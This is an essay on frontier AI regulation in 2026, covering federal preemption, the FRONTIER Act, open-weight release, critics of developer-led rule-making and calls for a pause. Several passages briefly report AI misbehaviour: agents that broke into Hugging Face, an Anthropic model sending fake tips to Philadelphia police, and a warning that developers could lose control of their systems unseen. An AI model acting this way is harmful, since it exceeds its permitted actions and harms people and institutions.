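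Agreeing on even a single definition can take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and Khan notes that four years later the government still had not settled how to define an incident that companies must report. OpenAI's blueprint relies on several comparable terms, including "severe risk", which it does not define.

OpenAI's blueprint pairs preemption with federal rules, calling for state laws to be overridden "with this comprehensive federal framework in place". But the framework could be "in place" when the president signs it or when CAISI can test a model. The blueprint explicitly delays mandatory evaluations until CAISI has enough expertise, but it sets no equally explicit condition for preemption.

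A fairly simple remedy is to keep state laws in place until their federal replacements are ready. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit that works on auditing, wants this, according to *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Lori Trahan's office. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would let a federal law preempt state laws only if it sets enforceable standards, requires substantive testing and includes a way to stop a dangerous release. OpenAI could accept the institute's condition and still get a single national standard, only later, but accepting the advocacy group's conditions would require it to drop its opposition to a power to block releases.

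### Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, published his own plan in July. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) compares it to FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under federal supervision. The industry would pay for a standards organisation, and the government would oversee it. Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) reports that developers would share new models with the organisation for review 30 days before launch. The reviews would be voluntary at first but could later become a condition of selling a model in the United States.

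Demis Hassabis's plan would be weaker than Anthropic's proposal at first but could eventually be stronger than OpenAI's. He also wants the watchdog he proposes to coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if dangers grow, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He issued the plan as a personal manifesto, so it does not necessarily commit Google to every part.

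Peers reports in *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support* that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called the idea "important" and that Altman also praised it. Such praise commits the companies to little while the reviews are voluntary. A similar doubt arose after the G7 summit in June, where AI executives offered to share oversight with governments through common standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) urged governments to accept only if they and civil society helped set the standards and could enforce them.

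Altman has his own international plan, a forum led by the United States that would certify countries and companies. Those that followed its rules would gain access to frontier models and markets. China is an obstacle because it has strong models of its own. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* raises a similar problem with Hassabis's plan, noting that it is unclear why Chinese competitors would heed an American standards body.

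The positions of xAI and Meta are harder to establish. Elon Musk often warns that superintelligence could threaten human existence, and he endorsed Amodei's call for pacing. Yet Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, describes the safety framework that xAI published under California's law as "barebones", with only general statements about how the company reduces risk. xAI complies with the law but discloses less than its competitors. Meta's chief scientist signed *Pacing the Frontier*, but the statement did not address preemption or government testing, so his signature is little evidence of which federal law Meta would accept.

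### The lighter-touch view

OpenAI's position is easily confused with a more deregulatory one because both would have federal law override state laws. In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, with almost no federal rules in their place. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. President Trump still wanted a federal law to override the states, and said of AI that "we can't stop it with foolish rules and even stupid rules".

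Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, drafted a statute based on this view in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*. He argues that prescriptive government rules on frontier risks are "likely to cause more problems than they solve". Under his draft, developers that spend heavily on research would disclose how they assess and reduce those risks, and companies with widely used chatbots would publish how they intend the models to behave. States could not pass laws aimed at AI developers on algorithmic pricing, discrimination, disclosure or mental health for three years. People harmed by AI could still sue under ordinary law.

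Ball would not require audits or government tests. He trusts courts to deal with harms after they happen, while OpenAI wants a federal agency to look for dangers beforehand. Courts can handle a defective product that injures a few customers, but they are poorly suited to an accident that kills thousands of people or bankrupts the company responsible. Ball acknowledges that liability law may eventually need profound changes.

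Investors and conservative policy groups are divided over regulation. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has funded Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict state rules, but another technology investor, Chamath Palihapitiya, called Hassabis's plan "well reasoned". Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, welcomes outside audits for a handful of frontier companies as long as Congress will "leave the rest of the ecosystem alone". The White House's position has also shifted, and by mid-2026, according to Bullock, senior officials were even considering compulsory licensing before release, modeled on the Food and Drug Administration's approach.

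### A federal floor or a federal ceiling

A federal floor sets a minimum that states may exceed, while a federal ceiling bars them from adding stricter rules. In June, the draft from Obernolte and Trahan proposed to override state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models for three years. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, objected in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

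In July the two representatives introduced a narrower version, the FRONTIER Act. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning outside audits, incident reports or transparency about catastrophic risk. It names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets of this ban. States would keep their laws on children, their own purchases of AI and how businesses use it.

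A national ceiling could change which developers must have a yearly audit. Illinois will require one from frontier developers with revenue above $500 million. The FRONTIER Act also requires a yearly audit, but only from developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and have revenue above $50 million. The table applies both rules to invented cases and assumes that a ceiling would displace the Illinois law.

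| Case | With a federal floor | With a federal ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| A frontier developer with $600 million in yearly revenue that has spent $800 million on AI | Illinois audit | No required audit |
| A frontier developer with $100 million in yearly revenue that has spent $2 billion on AI | Federal audit | Federal audit |
| Illinois later wants auditors to run their own tests for dangerous abilities | Illinois may require it | Illinois may not |

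The ceiling would not weaken oversight of the largest companies. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need a federally licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards are adequate, while the Illinois auditor only checks compliance. Bullock adds that developers pay the Illinois auditors and the state lacks the staff and rule-making powers to supervise them, so the auditors may compete to be the least troublesome. A federal agency could license auditors and remove bad ones.

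Bullock's main worry about a federal ceiling is that it would block laws that states have yet to write. State legislatures have passed frontier safety laws much more easily than Congress has, and new evidence of danger could lead them to pass stronger ones. A broad ceiling might leave the country with a framework designed for the models of 2026. He therefore thought the June draft would do more harm than good, although he considered its federal rules the best yet proposed. After the sponsors narrowed the preemption and tightened the auditing rules, he called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Lori Trahan's office reported that Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, had also come round to supporting it.

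A common national rule can be strong. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 90 days at a time. Senate negotiators were considering a similar bill in September, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Their draft would override state laws, but it would also require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes and let the government block unsafe releases, subject to challenge in court. Anthropic also accepts federal preemption of state laws if the federal law is strong enough. A developer can therefore support both a single national standard and a government power to block models, so OpenAI's case against that power has to rest on the risks of giving government a veto.

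## The case for open release of model weights

Supporters of open weights consider closed developers' control over their models dangerous in itself, because it lets a few companies decide who may use a powerful technology and on what terms.

Supporters of open release organised in July 2026, after Moonshot's Kimi K3 showed that an open Chinese model could rival the best American ones. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese open models. Nvidia, Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face and 21 others responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions". In *Open letters about AI development* (2026), the software developer Willison put the number of signatories at 235 by 2 August. Google and OpenAI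 signed late. Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

The signatories acknowledged "real and distinct risks", including the difficulty of tracing modified versions, but thought the benefits justified accepting them.

### What open weights are supposed to achieve

In Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg makes the broadest argument for open release, which is that it spreads power. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he argues, that person would win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are today. He applies the same reasoning to business and hacking. He also doubts that any single AI system could be good for everybody, because people want different things. The campaign group Fight for the Future (2026)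 says it has worked to destroy Meta's "surveillance capitalist" business, but it too supports open-source AI, which it considers vital to stop oligarchs from controlling everything.

The lawyer example supports wide access to AI, which a cheap closed service could also provide. Open weights would make that access permanent. When export controls took Anthropic's two models offline in June, customers lost them for nearly three weeks. A business running downloaded weights would have kept working, but it would have needed the hardware to run them. Meta's largest open model has 816 billion parameters and needs two high-end Apple desktop computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each, so most people would still rent access from a hosting company, though they could choose between several.

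Open weights make users less dependent on a model's developer. A hospital or bank that runs a model on its own machines can keep its records there and adapt the model to its work. The law firm Mishcon de Reya lists sensitive data analysis, regulated work and authorised security testing among the legitimate uses of open models. Foreign governments have a further reason to want open models, because the US government can cut off access to an American service but cannot recall weights that have already been downloaded. However, these governments still rely on others to train the next model.

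**Research and small companies.** Outsiders can usually only send prompts to a closed model and read the answers. With the weights, a researcher can study what happens inside the model, retrain it, and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same system. Few universities could afford to train a comparable model. Startups benefit for similar reasons, and they can use a cheap specialised model for routine work and pay for a frontier model only when they need one.

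The signatories compare open weights to open-source software, where many programmers look for flaws and fix them. They add that a few closed models would be single points of failure and could fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. The comparison is only partly right, because nobody can read billions of numerical weights line by line as programmers read source code. A developer that finds a flaw can also publish a corrected model but cannot make anyone replace the old one, so open weights help people discover problems more than they help developers correct them.

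**Defence.** The signatories argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar strength to find and repair weaknesses. Zuckerberg gives the example of Hugging Face, which relied on open models to patch vulnerabilities while dealing with its security incident. He expects that if everyone had a superhuman cybersecurity model, all systems would become more secure.

In the reply Anthropic published on 27 July, Amodei agrees that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition for at least some uses, and he calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He disagrees about safeguards and defence, where he thinks the opposite of what the signatories claim is at least as likely. His main example is biology. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while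 developing and distributing a vaccine would take years.

Zuckerberg has a less confident answer to biological risk than to hacking. He writes that there are few precedents to show how likely an attack is, and he would rather restrict dangerous materials and speed up the approval of new treatments than limit what models know. If harmful cases began to appear, he would change the strategy. Changing it at that point is a reasonable plan for a closed model, which its developer can withdraw, but a much weaker one for an open model, because copies would remain in circulation after the first attack. The defensive argument is strongest for software, where a fix can reach millions of machines within days, though its strength in each case depends on how much an open release adds to what attackers can already do.

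### Why supporters distrust closed developers

A free model limits what a closed developer can charge. Michele Catasta, president of the coding company Replit, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure". Catasta thought everyone would welcome this, but companies that sell access to closed models have less reason to. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which had not signed the letter at the time, would gain the most from a crackdown on open weights.

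In 2024, Mark Zuckerberg claimed that closed providers "consistently lobby governments against open source", partly because open release would undercut their revenue (Hugging Face, *9 Notable Quotes From Mark Zuckerberg's Essay*). More recently, OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied the US government for help against Chinese open models or large-scale distillation, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another, lets a developer catch up cheaply. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. Axios reports that critics consider Anthropic poorly placed to complain, because it had to settle a $1.5 billion copyright lawsuit over pirated books.

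Rules can also favour closed models without mentioning openness. If a law required developers to monitor every user or withdraw a model on request, only developers of closed models could comply. Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's concerns about cybersecurity credible, but warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies without stopping sophisticated attackers.

Amodei replies that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open weights. He writes that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition but do nothing about criminals or hostile states. He instead wants action against industrial-scale distillation, in addition to the chip controls and mandatory safety tests he had already proposed. The tests would cover both open and closed models.

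His opposition to a ban counts against the simplest form of the accusation, since Anthropic would probably have gained customers from one. But all three of his preferred measures could also help Anthropic commercially. Chip controls and action against distillation would slow the Chinese companies that offer cheaper alternatives to Claude. Mandatory tests could be harder for open developers to satisfy, because a realistic test has to cover what a model can do after someone removes its safeguards. These commercial benefits don't make the measures wrong, but they mean legislators can infer little from Anthropic's support about whether the measures are justified.

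The two sides are closer on distillation than they appear. The signatories defend it as a normal technique but want "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" against unlawful copying, a phrase Amodei endorses. Zuckerberg goes further than the signatories, arguing that American developers should be free to learn from anything they can observe.

### Principles and profits

An argument for openness can be true even if the company making it has a commercial motive, but the motive can help predict when the company will stop acting on the argument. Cases where openness would cost the company money are the most informative.

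By that standard, Nvidia's support is uninformative, because the company has not had to choose between supporting open models and protecting its sales. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to promote the letter, saying that open models strengthen security, speed up innovation and enable sovereignty. He may believe this, but Nvidia also sells the chips that run these models. Forlini notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend less on Nvidia, partly by designing their own chips, so users of open models could become its main customers over time.

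Hugging Face is in a similar position because its platform distributes open models and becomes more useful as developers publish more of them. Investors such as Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator and General Catalyst, which all signed, back startups that would otherwise pay closed developers for AI. Mistral, a French company, can offer European customers an alternative to American and Chinese suppliers. However, it does not always publish weights immediately. Lambert (2026) observed in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that Mistral announced Mistral Large 4 in October before releasing its weights.

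Chinese companies have become the most important developers of open models. Lambert estimates that until mid-October, more than 20 of their models were better than the best Western open model. Yet Lambert also finds that Western models attract far more users than Chinese models of the same size and performance. Open weights probably help Chinese developers win over reluctant foreign customers, who can run the models without sending data to China. Releasing weights can also bring in revenue. Lambert reports that several prominent open developers now require large companies to sign a separate agreement that gives the developer a share of what those companies earn by reselling access.

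Amodei also describes the distillation behind some Chinese open models as backed by a state that wants to overtake the United States. But he says the most dangerous Chinese model might be a secret one, trained for the army and the security services. If he is right, restricting open release would not address his greatest fear.

Academic researchers and campaigners have less money at stake. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, signed the letter, as did LMSYS, a research organisation that grew out of American universities. Researchers benefit from open weights, which make much of their work possible, but they do not profit from selling chips or weakening a competitor. The campaign group Fight for the Future agreed with Zuckerberg, although opposing him would have been easier.

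The closed developers look much the same under this test. Anthropic says it keeps its weights private for safety, but this also protects its revenue, so its conduct reveals no more about its motives than Nvidia's does. OpenAI gave up little by signing because its best models stay closed. Forlini suggests that OpenAI may mainly fear a government that decides which models companies can offer. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had to work "very closely with the government" before it released GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

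### Meta's change of course

Meta is the best test case because its commercial interests changed. In 2024 it was the leading American defender of open weights. Zuckerberg wrote that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future" and would keep power out of the hands of a few companies (Fortune, 2025). He also openly gave business reasons. Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for phones, and he did not want to depend on a competitor's platform again. Meta also did not sell access to its models, so giving Llama away cost it no revenue.

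A year later Zuckerberg was more cautious. SiliconANGLE (2025) quoted him saying that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model, which The Next Web's *Meta's Muse Spark is here* (2026) called a break from its Llama heritage. Meta cited safety concerns as its reason for withholding the weights, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against 'Closed' AI*. Oman Observer's *Meta unveils an open version of its most powerful AI model* (2026) reported that people were paying to use Muse Spark by the summer, which gave Meta revenue that an open release could undercut.

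In his August essay, Zuckerberg promised only to "resume releasing some open source models". Meta released Muse Glimmer, a small model, the same day. In October it unveiled its most capable model, Muse Wonder, and kept it closed. A few days later it published the weights of a less capable model, Muse Spark Open (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons (Kitson, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, 2026).

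Muse Spark Open also comes with conditions. A company that earns more than $20 million a month and builds the model into its products needs a separate licence from Meta. Products must display "Built with Muse", and users must accept a policy on permitted uses. Lambert says this policy alone makes the model "extremely not open-source" by software standards. Lambert also says the conditions extend to the model's outputs, so it is unclear whether developers can safely train other models on those outputs.

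Observers disagree about why Meta returned to open weights. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* cites customers' rising AI costs and desire for more control. Kitson links the decision to the EU AI Act's exemptions for open-source models. That explanation is less convincing for the larger model, because the exemptions require a genuinely open licence and, as Constantin (2026) noted in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, do not apply to models that pose systemic risk.

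Meta's commitment to openness seems to have weakened when openness became expensive. But its models had also become more capable, so a sincere concern about safety would have led to the same change. Zuckerberg now says the most dangerous scenario is a developer that keeps powerful models for itself. Customers can use a closed commercial product, but they depend on Meta's terms in much the way he warned about in 2024.

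### Between open and closed

A developer can combine several partial forms of openness.

| Option | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Access widens in steps, with checks between them | The developer cannot undo the last step |
| Delayed release | The developer publishes weights months after the closed version | Open users stay behind |
| Access for vetted researchers | Approved outsiders study the model under an agreement | The developer chooses who may study it |
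| Smaller models only | The developer publishes small models and keeps the largest | Outsiders cannot inspect the most capable systems |

OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages in 2019, publishing larger versions over about nine months while it watched for misuse. Meta combined stages with a delay for Muse Spark. It published the open model after version 1.3 was available, and Lambert thinks the open model is probably version 1.2 with extra safety training. Such a delay gives a developer time to see how people abuse the closed version, and gives defenders time to fix weaknesses. It also protects sales of the newest model, so a cautious developer and a purely commercial one might choose the same schedule.

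Vetted access can fail if researchers receive a copy of the weights. Meta gave the first Llama model only to approved applicants in 2023, and someone posted it online within about a week. A developer can prevent such leaks by letting researchers work on its own servers, but it can then end an inconvenient study by closing the researchers' accounts.

Releasing only small models is the easiest compromise for a company that sells large ones. Meta's Muse Glimmer, for example, has 30 billion parameters and runs on a personal computer with a single graphics card. Meta released it under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, without the revenue limits it placed on the larger model. Small models give hobbyists and small businesses most of the practical benefits of openness, but they do little for the balance of power Zuckerberg describes as long as developers keep their strongest systems to themselves.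 Size is also an unreliable guide to danger, because small models keep improving.

Amodei and Mishcon de Reya both think rules should depend on what a model can do, not on whether its weights are open. Under such rules, a developer could support mandatory testing and still publish any model that passed. Zuckerberg opposes a fixed review period because he thinks the United States could lose its lead with a delay of even a month. He would instead give officials checkpoints, saved copies of a model from partway through its training, so they could start securing critical systems before the model was finished. Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for each release, but Zuckerberg does not propose letting the government block a release.

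## The case that developers should not lead rule-making

Amodei, Altman, Hassabis and Zuckerberg have each published a plan for governing AI, and each leads a company the plan would regulate. Public-interest critics, many of them academics and journalists, argue that private companies have no democratic authority to lead rule-making and that their proposals leave out most of the harm AI does. Other critics, mostly researchers who fear that AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity, think even Anthropic asks for far too little.

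### Democratic standing

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, replied to Amodei's September essay within days in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He believes Amodei is sincere and agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he thinks it is a mistake to let the industry shape its own regulation, "even if we grant the good intentions of its leaders". He points out that Anthropic kept preparing to go public while its chief executive was warning of catastrophe. In his view, all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, which could revise them whenever they got in its way.

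Karpf's main example is the embedded evaluator. Amodei had compared these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there only because the government requires it, and that such monitoring doesn't work without the threat of heavy fines. He also doubts that evaluators could stay independent. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he argues that an evaluator who sits beside Anthropic's staff, does similar work and earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for a job there. If evaluators earned the same as the staff, the money would come from people with a stake in Anthropic. He expects the result to resemble Enron's relationship with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved its misleading accounts.

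Karpf goes too far in saying that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. The September essay called on governments to make other companies admit evaluators, and the November principles would make this a legal duty. But that duty would not settle who pays the evaluators or who can dismiss them. Bank supervisors also earn less than many of the people they watch, and some later take jobs at banks, but they can still do their work because they answer to a public authority that the bank cannot dismiss.

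Arrangements between companies and the White House raise the same concern. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the administration's accord with AI companies lets them define the scope of their own oversight. Amodei cites the accord favourably because it recommends steps similar to embedded evaluation. The industry has also requested an antitrust exemption that would let competitors coordinate on safety. Hanley and Rao (2026) call this request a "ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, but Benton thinks companies need legal protection before they can restrain themselves together. A speed limit passed by Congress would avoid much of this dispute, because companies that obey a statute have not made a private agreement.

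The critics differ on who should decide instead. Karpf, citing the former Federal Trade Commission chair Lina Khan, thinks the commission could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm. Daly (2026), in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, wants teachers to have a say over AI in classrooms and residents a say over nearby data centres. She cites Stanford's finding that industry produced more than 90% of notable AI models in 2025.

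The most ambitious plan is a global citizens' assembly, which the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026). It would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. The assembly could decide how much risk to accept in return for faster medical research, a question of values on which engineers have no special authority. However, it would need governments to enforce its decisions, and a government that feared losing a race with China might refuse.

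### What "safety" leaves out

Developers usually describe risk as a property of a model, which they can measure and reduce. *Who Is AI Risk For?* (Domino and Weedon, 2026) argues that people choose which risks to name and measure, and that technical language hides this choice and favours technical fixes over rights, accountability and remedies for people whom AI has already harmed. The state laws illustrate the point. If software wrongly rejects a job applicant, or a company trains a model on someone's private messages, the harm falls far below the laws' thresholds for casualties and damage.

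Brian Merchant, journalist in residence at the AI Now Institute, makes a similar complaint about the much-criticised draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October. The draft would let the government block a model only for risks above similar thresholds. *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (2026) points out that these thresholds would have excluded every incident of the previous summer, including the break-in at Hugging Face and the fake tips that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. Merchant exaggerates when he describes the thresholds as permission to kill dozens of people without penalty. They limit only the government's power to block a model, and Amodei says that complying with AI regulation should not protect a company from lawsuits. But Merchant is right that a company could support such a bill without having to fix the failures that had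 just alarmed the public.

The AI Now Institute, an independent research group, has a much broader agenda than the developers, one that covers data centres and the apps that turn nurses into gig workers. The institute's *Press* page quotes its senior director, Kate Brennan, describing an OpenAI policy essay as the work of a company advocating "for policies for its own benefit". Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, separates real safety concerns from what she considers unsubstantiated claims about extinction. She also points to risk assessment, an established field with rigorous standards and methods.

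Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, argue that a narrow law would fail even at its own aims. Developers train models on data from the web, social media and data brokers, run them on cloud services, and reach users through search engines and app stores. Congress never properly regulated these markets, so a few large companies came to dominate them. They compare this neglect to "technical debt", the programmer's term for shortcuts that make later changes to software harder. They want Congress to fix its regulation of these underlying markets and create a new expert agency, instead of adding another narrow law for frontier AI.

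The charge of narrowness applies more to the developers' bills than to their writing as a whole. Amodei lists serious economic disruption among AI's main risks, and his June essay discusses tax and job displacement. But none of his five principles for legislation deals with work, privacy or consumer protection. A frontier law can reasonably leave these subjects out, just as a law on aircraft safety does not have to set pilots' wages. The omission becomes a fault if Congress then considers AI dealt with, or if the law overrides state protections on other subjects.

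Concern about present harms is also compatible with fear of extinction. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has backing from organisations including the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, as well as the campaign groups Pause AI and ControlAI.

### Why the AI Futures Project wants a pause

Lifland published the AI Futures Project's response on 1 December, the day after Amodei's second essay on pacing. He supports most of Amodei's proposals for legislation but thinks they would leave the risk far too high.

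**Why slowing down at home is not enough.** Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and he says little in the essay about international agreements. Lifland infers that Amodei thinks a domestic slowdown could probably make them that small. Lifland disagrees because he expects the research to take much longer. Even if AI speeds it up, he does not believe developers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to make a superintelligent system pursue the goals they intend. He therefore thinks the United States cannot both finish the work and keep its short lead over China unless an agreement slows both countries.

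An early pause would buy time for negotiations and show China that the United States is serious. If the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race regardless, he would let development resume as slowly as possible without losing to China, and look for other ways to slow China down. His plan is therefore more conditional than a call to stop and hope that others follow.

**Anthropic's own measures would gain little time.** In Lifland's model, Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait, if it lasted throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Delaying a training run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research would continue in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of delaying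 a training run. He still considers the 14-day wait useful practice for a longer one.

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He says authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he believes developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts his belief in safe development more than he argues for it. But Lifland's estimate of many years of research is also a judgement, since nobody can measure how much remains.

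An unnecessary pause would delay medical treatments, and Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. An inadequate slowdown could lead to an irreversible loss of control. This difference favours Lifland if a pause would lead to a deal, but a pause could also weaken the American position. Each month of talks would reduce the US lead, so China might gain by prolonging them. The two governments have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is far simpler than verifying that neither is secretly training a stronger model.

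### Whether to work at a frontier company

Yoshua Bengio, whose research on deep learning helped make today's models possible, thinks the people who build them should reconsider their jobs. In October he wrote an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), to the researchers he trained and others who learned from his work. He writes that he played down his colleagues' warnings for years because he loved the work and did not want to believe it could do harm.

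Bengio concedes that employees have much better information and resources than outsiders, and he does not condemn those who stay. But he thinks safety teams are not slowing the race enough, partly because their work can conflict with the company's main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also doubts strong regulation will arrive in time, although the companies are asking for it. He quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September and described an "atmosphere of almost resignation" among colleagues who had accepted the race and were trying to do their part safely.

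Benton, who left around the same time, says his former colleagues face a dilemma because less conscientious people may replace them if they stop, but they may take part in enormous harm if they continue.

Developers use the same argument to justify their companies. Amodei, for example, warns that declining to build AI would leave it to authoritarian states. Karpf could accept this argument and keep his main objection, because it helps explain why a cautious company might build AI but not why that company should help write the rules. Bengio rejects the argument. He observes that each American company claims it must win because only it will use the technology morally, and he thinks none of them is ready to build it safely. The argument is also weak against an international pause that inspectors could verify, because no other developer would take the lead. It is stronger if no such deal is possible,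 and Bengio himself recalls that a 1946 American offer to place atomic weapons under international control failed within a year.

Whether an employee should leave depends on the job. A researcher who makes models more capable contributes directly to the race, and leaving slows it at least a little. If a monitoring specialist leaves, the company may continue at the same speed with worse safeguards. People who put safety first are more likely to have jobs like monitoring, so Bengio's advice could backfire unless they do something more useful elsewhere.

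Bengio suggests LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. He has an interest in the matter, since he is recruiting for LawZero in the same letter. Wiblin (2026), who interviewed him, reports that critics doubt the approach would be technically sound in practice and fear it could arrive too late, because matching the leading models is so expensive.

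Benton's move to METR may be a better use of an insider's knowledge in the short term. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that effective altruism, a movement closely involved in AI safety, has grown too close to the AI companies. Benton's move would also help with this problem, since more experts without jobs or shares at those companies would give legislators advisers they could trust more easily. But METR needs companies to let it in and employees to speak frankly, so its work could become harder if all safety-minded staff left.

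### Do lawmakers need the companies' knowledge?

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the October draft partly by saying that federal policymakers wanted to see the company's framework written as a bill. Legislators do need technical help, but they can get much of it elsewhere.

For a general account of the risks, lawmakers can turn to the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. Its second edition covers accelerating capabilities, growing risks and slower progress on safeguards (Transformer, *Yoshua Bengio*, 2026). Lawmakers can also draft a bill without a company. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considers Anthropic's later draft much weaker. Anthropic's greater knowledge of the technology evidently did not lead it to write a stricter bill.

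Outsiders can also test models and investigate accidents if they have access. Amodei's description of the agents that attacked Hugging Face draws on an investigation by METR. But Karpf quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who says METR has too few staff and no authority over Anthropic "that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". Government evaluators could have permanent legal authority, though CAISI's small budget would make it hard to match the industry's salaries. Officials could guarantee access, and independent researchers could supply some of the skill.

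Only developers know how they train their models, how they use them internally and which accidents they narrowly avoided. Benton warns that a developer could lose control of its systems without the public ever finding out. This knowledge is the best reason to involve developers, but they can share it without proposing the rules. A legislature can order them to hand over records and answer questions, as it does with other industries, and former employees can advise legislators on what to ask for.

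### What each critic would accept from a developer

Most of these critics direct their demands at governments or the public, so some entries below follow from their arguments and are not explicit offers.

| Critic | What a developer could do | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Karpf | Accept monitoring and liability that the government enforces | Inviting evaluators on its own terms |
| Merchant | Obey rules that public institutions write, including state laws | Designing its own regulation |
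| Ramzanali and Lenhart | Accept an expert agency and rules on data and markets | Supporting a law on frontier risks alone |
| Landemore | Follow the pace that a citizens' assembly sets | Agreeing a pace with other companies |
| Benton | Disclose its progress and near-misses, and let outsiders check it against minimum standards | Following a framework that has no minimum standard |
| Lifland | Back mandatory tests and blocking power now, then a pause and an international deal | Short waiting periods |
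| Bengio | Slow down until it can build AI safely | Safety work that mainly helps it ship the next model |

A developer could largely satisfy most of these critics by opening its records and accepting strict rules written by others. But their demands conflict over lobbying. Lifland's plan needs political support for a pause, which a leading developer could help build in Washington. Merchant sees the companies' money and influence there as part of the problem, so campaigning harder for strict laws would move a developer closer to Lifland's position and further from Merchant's.

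## Whether stricter rules shut out competitors

A company can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more, which is a reason to be suspicious when a company lobbies for strict laws. Anthropic's requests for mandatory testing and blocking power could come from fear of catastrophe, from a wish to keep smaller companies out, or from both, and its public statements would look much the same in each case. The effect on competition matters whatever the motive, because even a sincere developer can ask for a rule that leaves customers with fewer companies to choose from.

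### Why a company might want regulation

Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that industries usually seek the regulation they are under and benefit most from it. Cash from the state would soon attract new firms to share it, so an industry with enough political power tries to control who may enter. Stigler's examples include the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. Industries also want the state to suppress substitutes for their products and encourage products used with them. Butter producers, he writes, want to suppress margarine and encourage bread.

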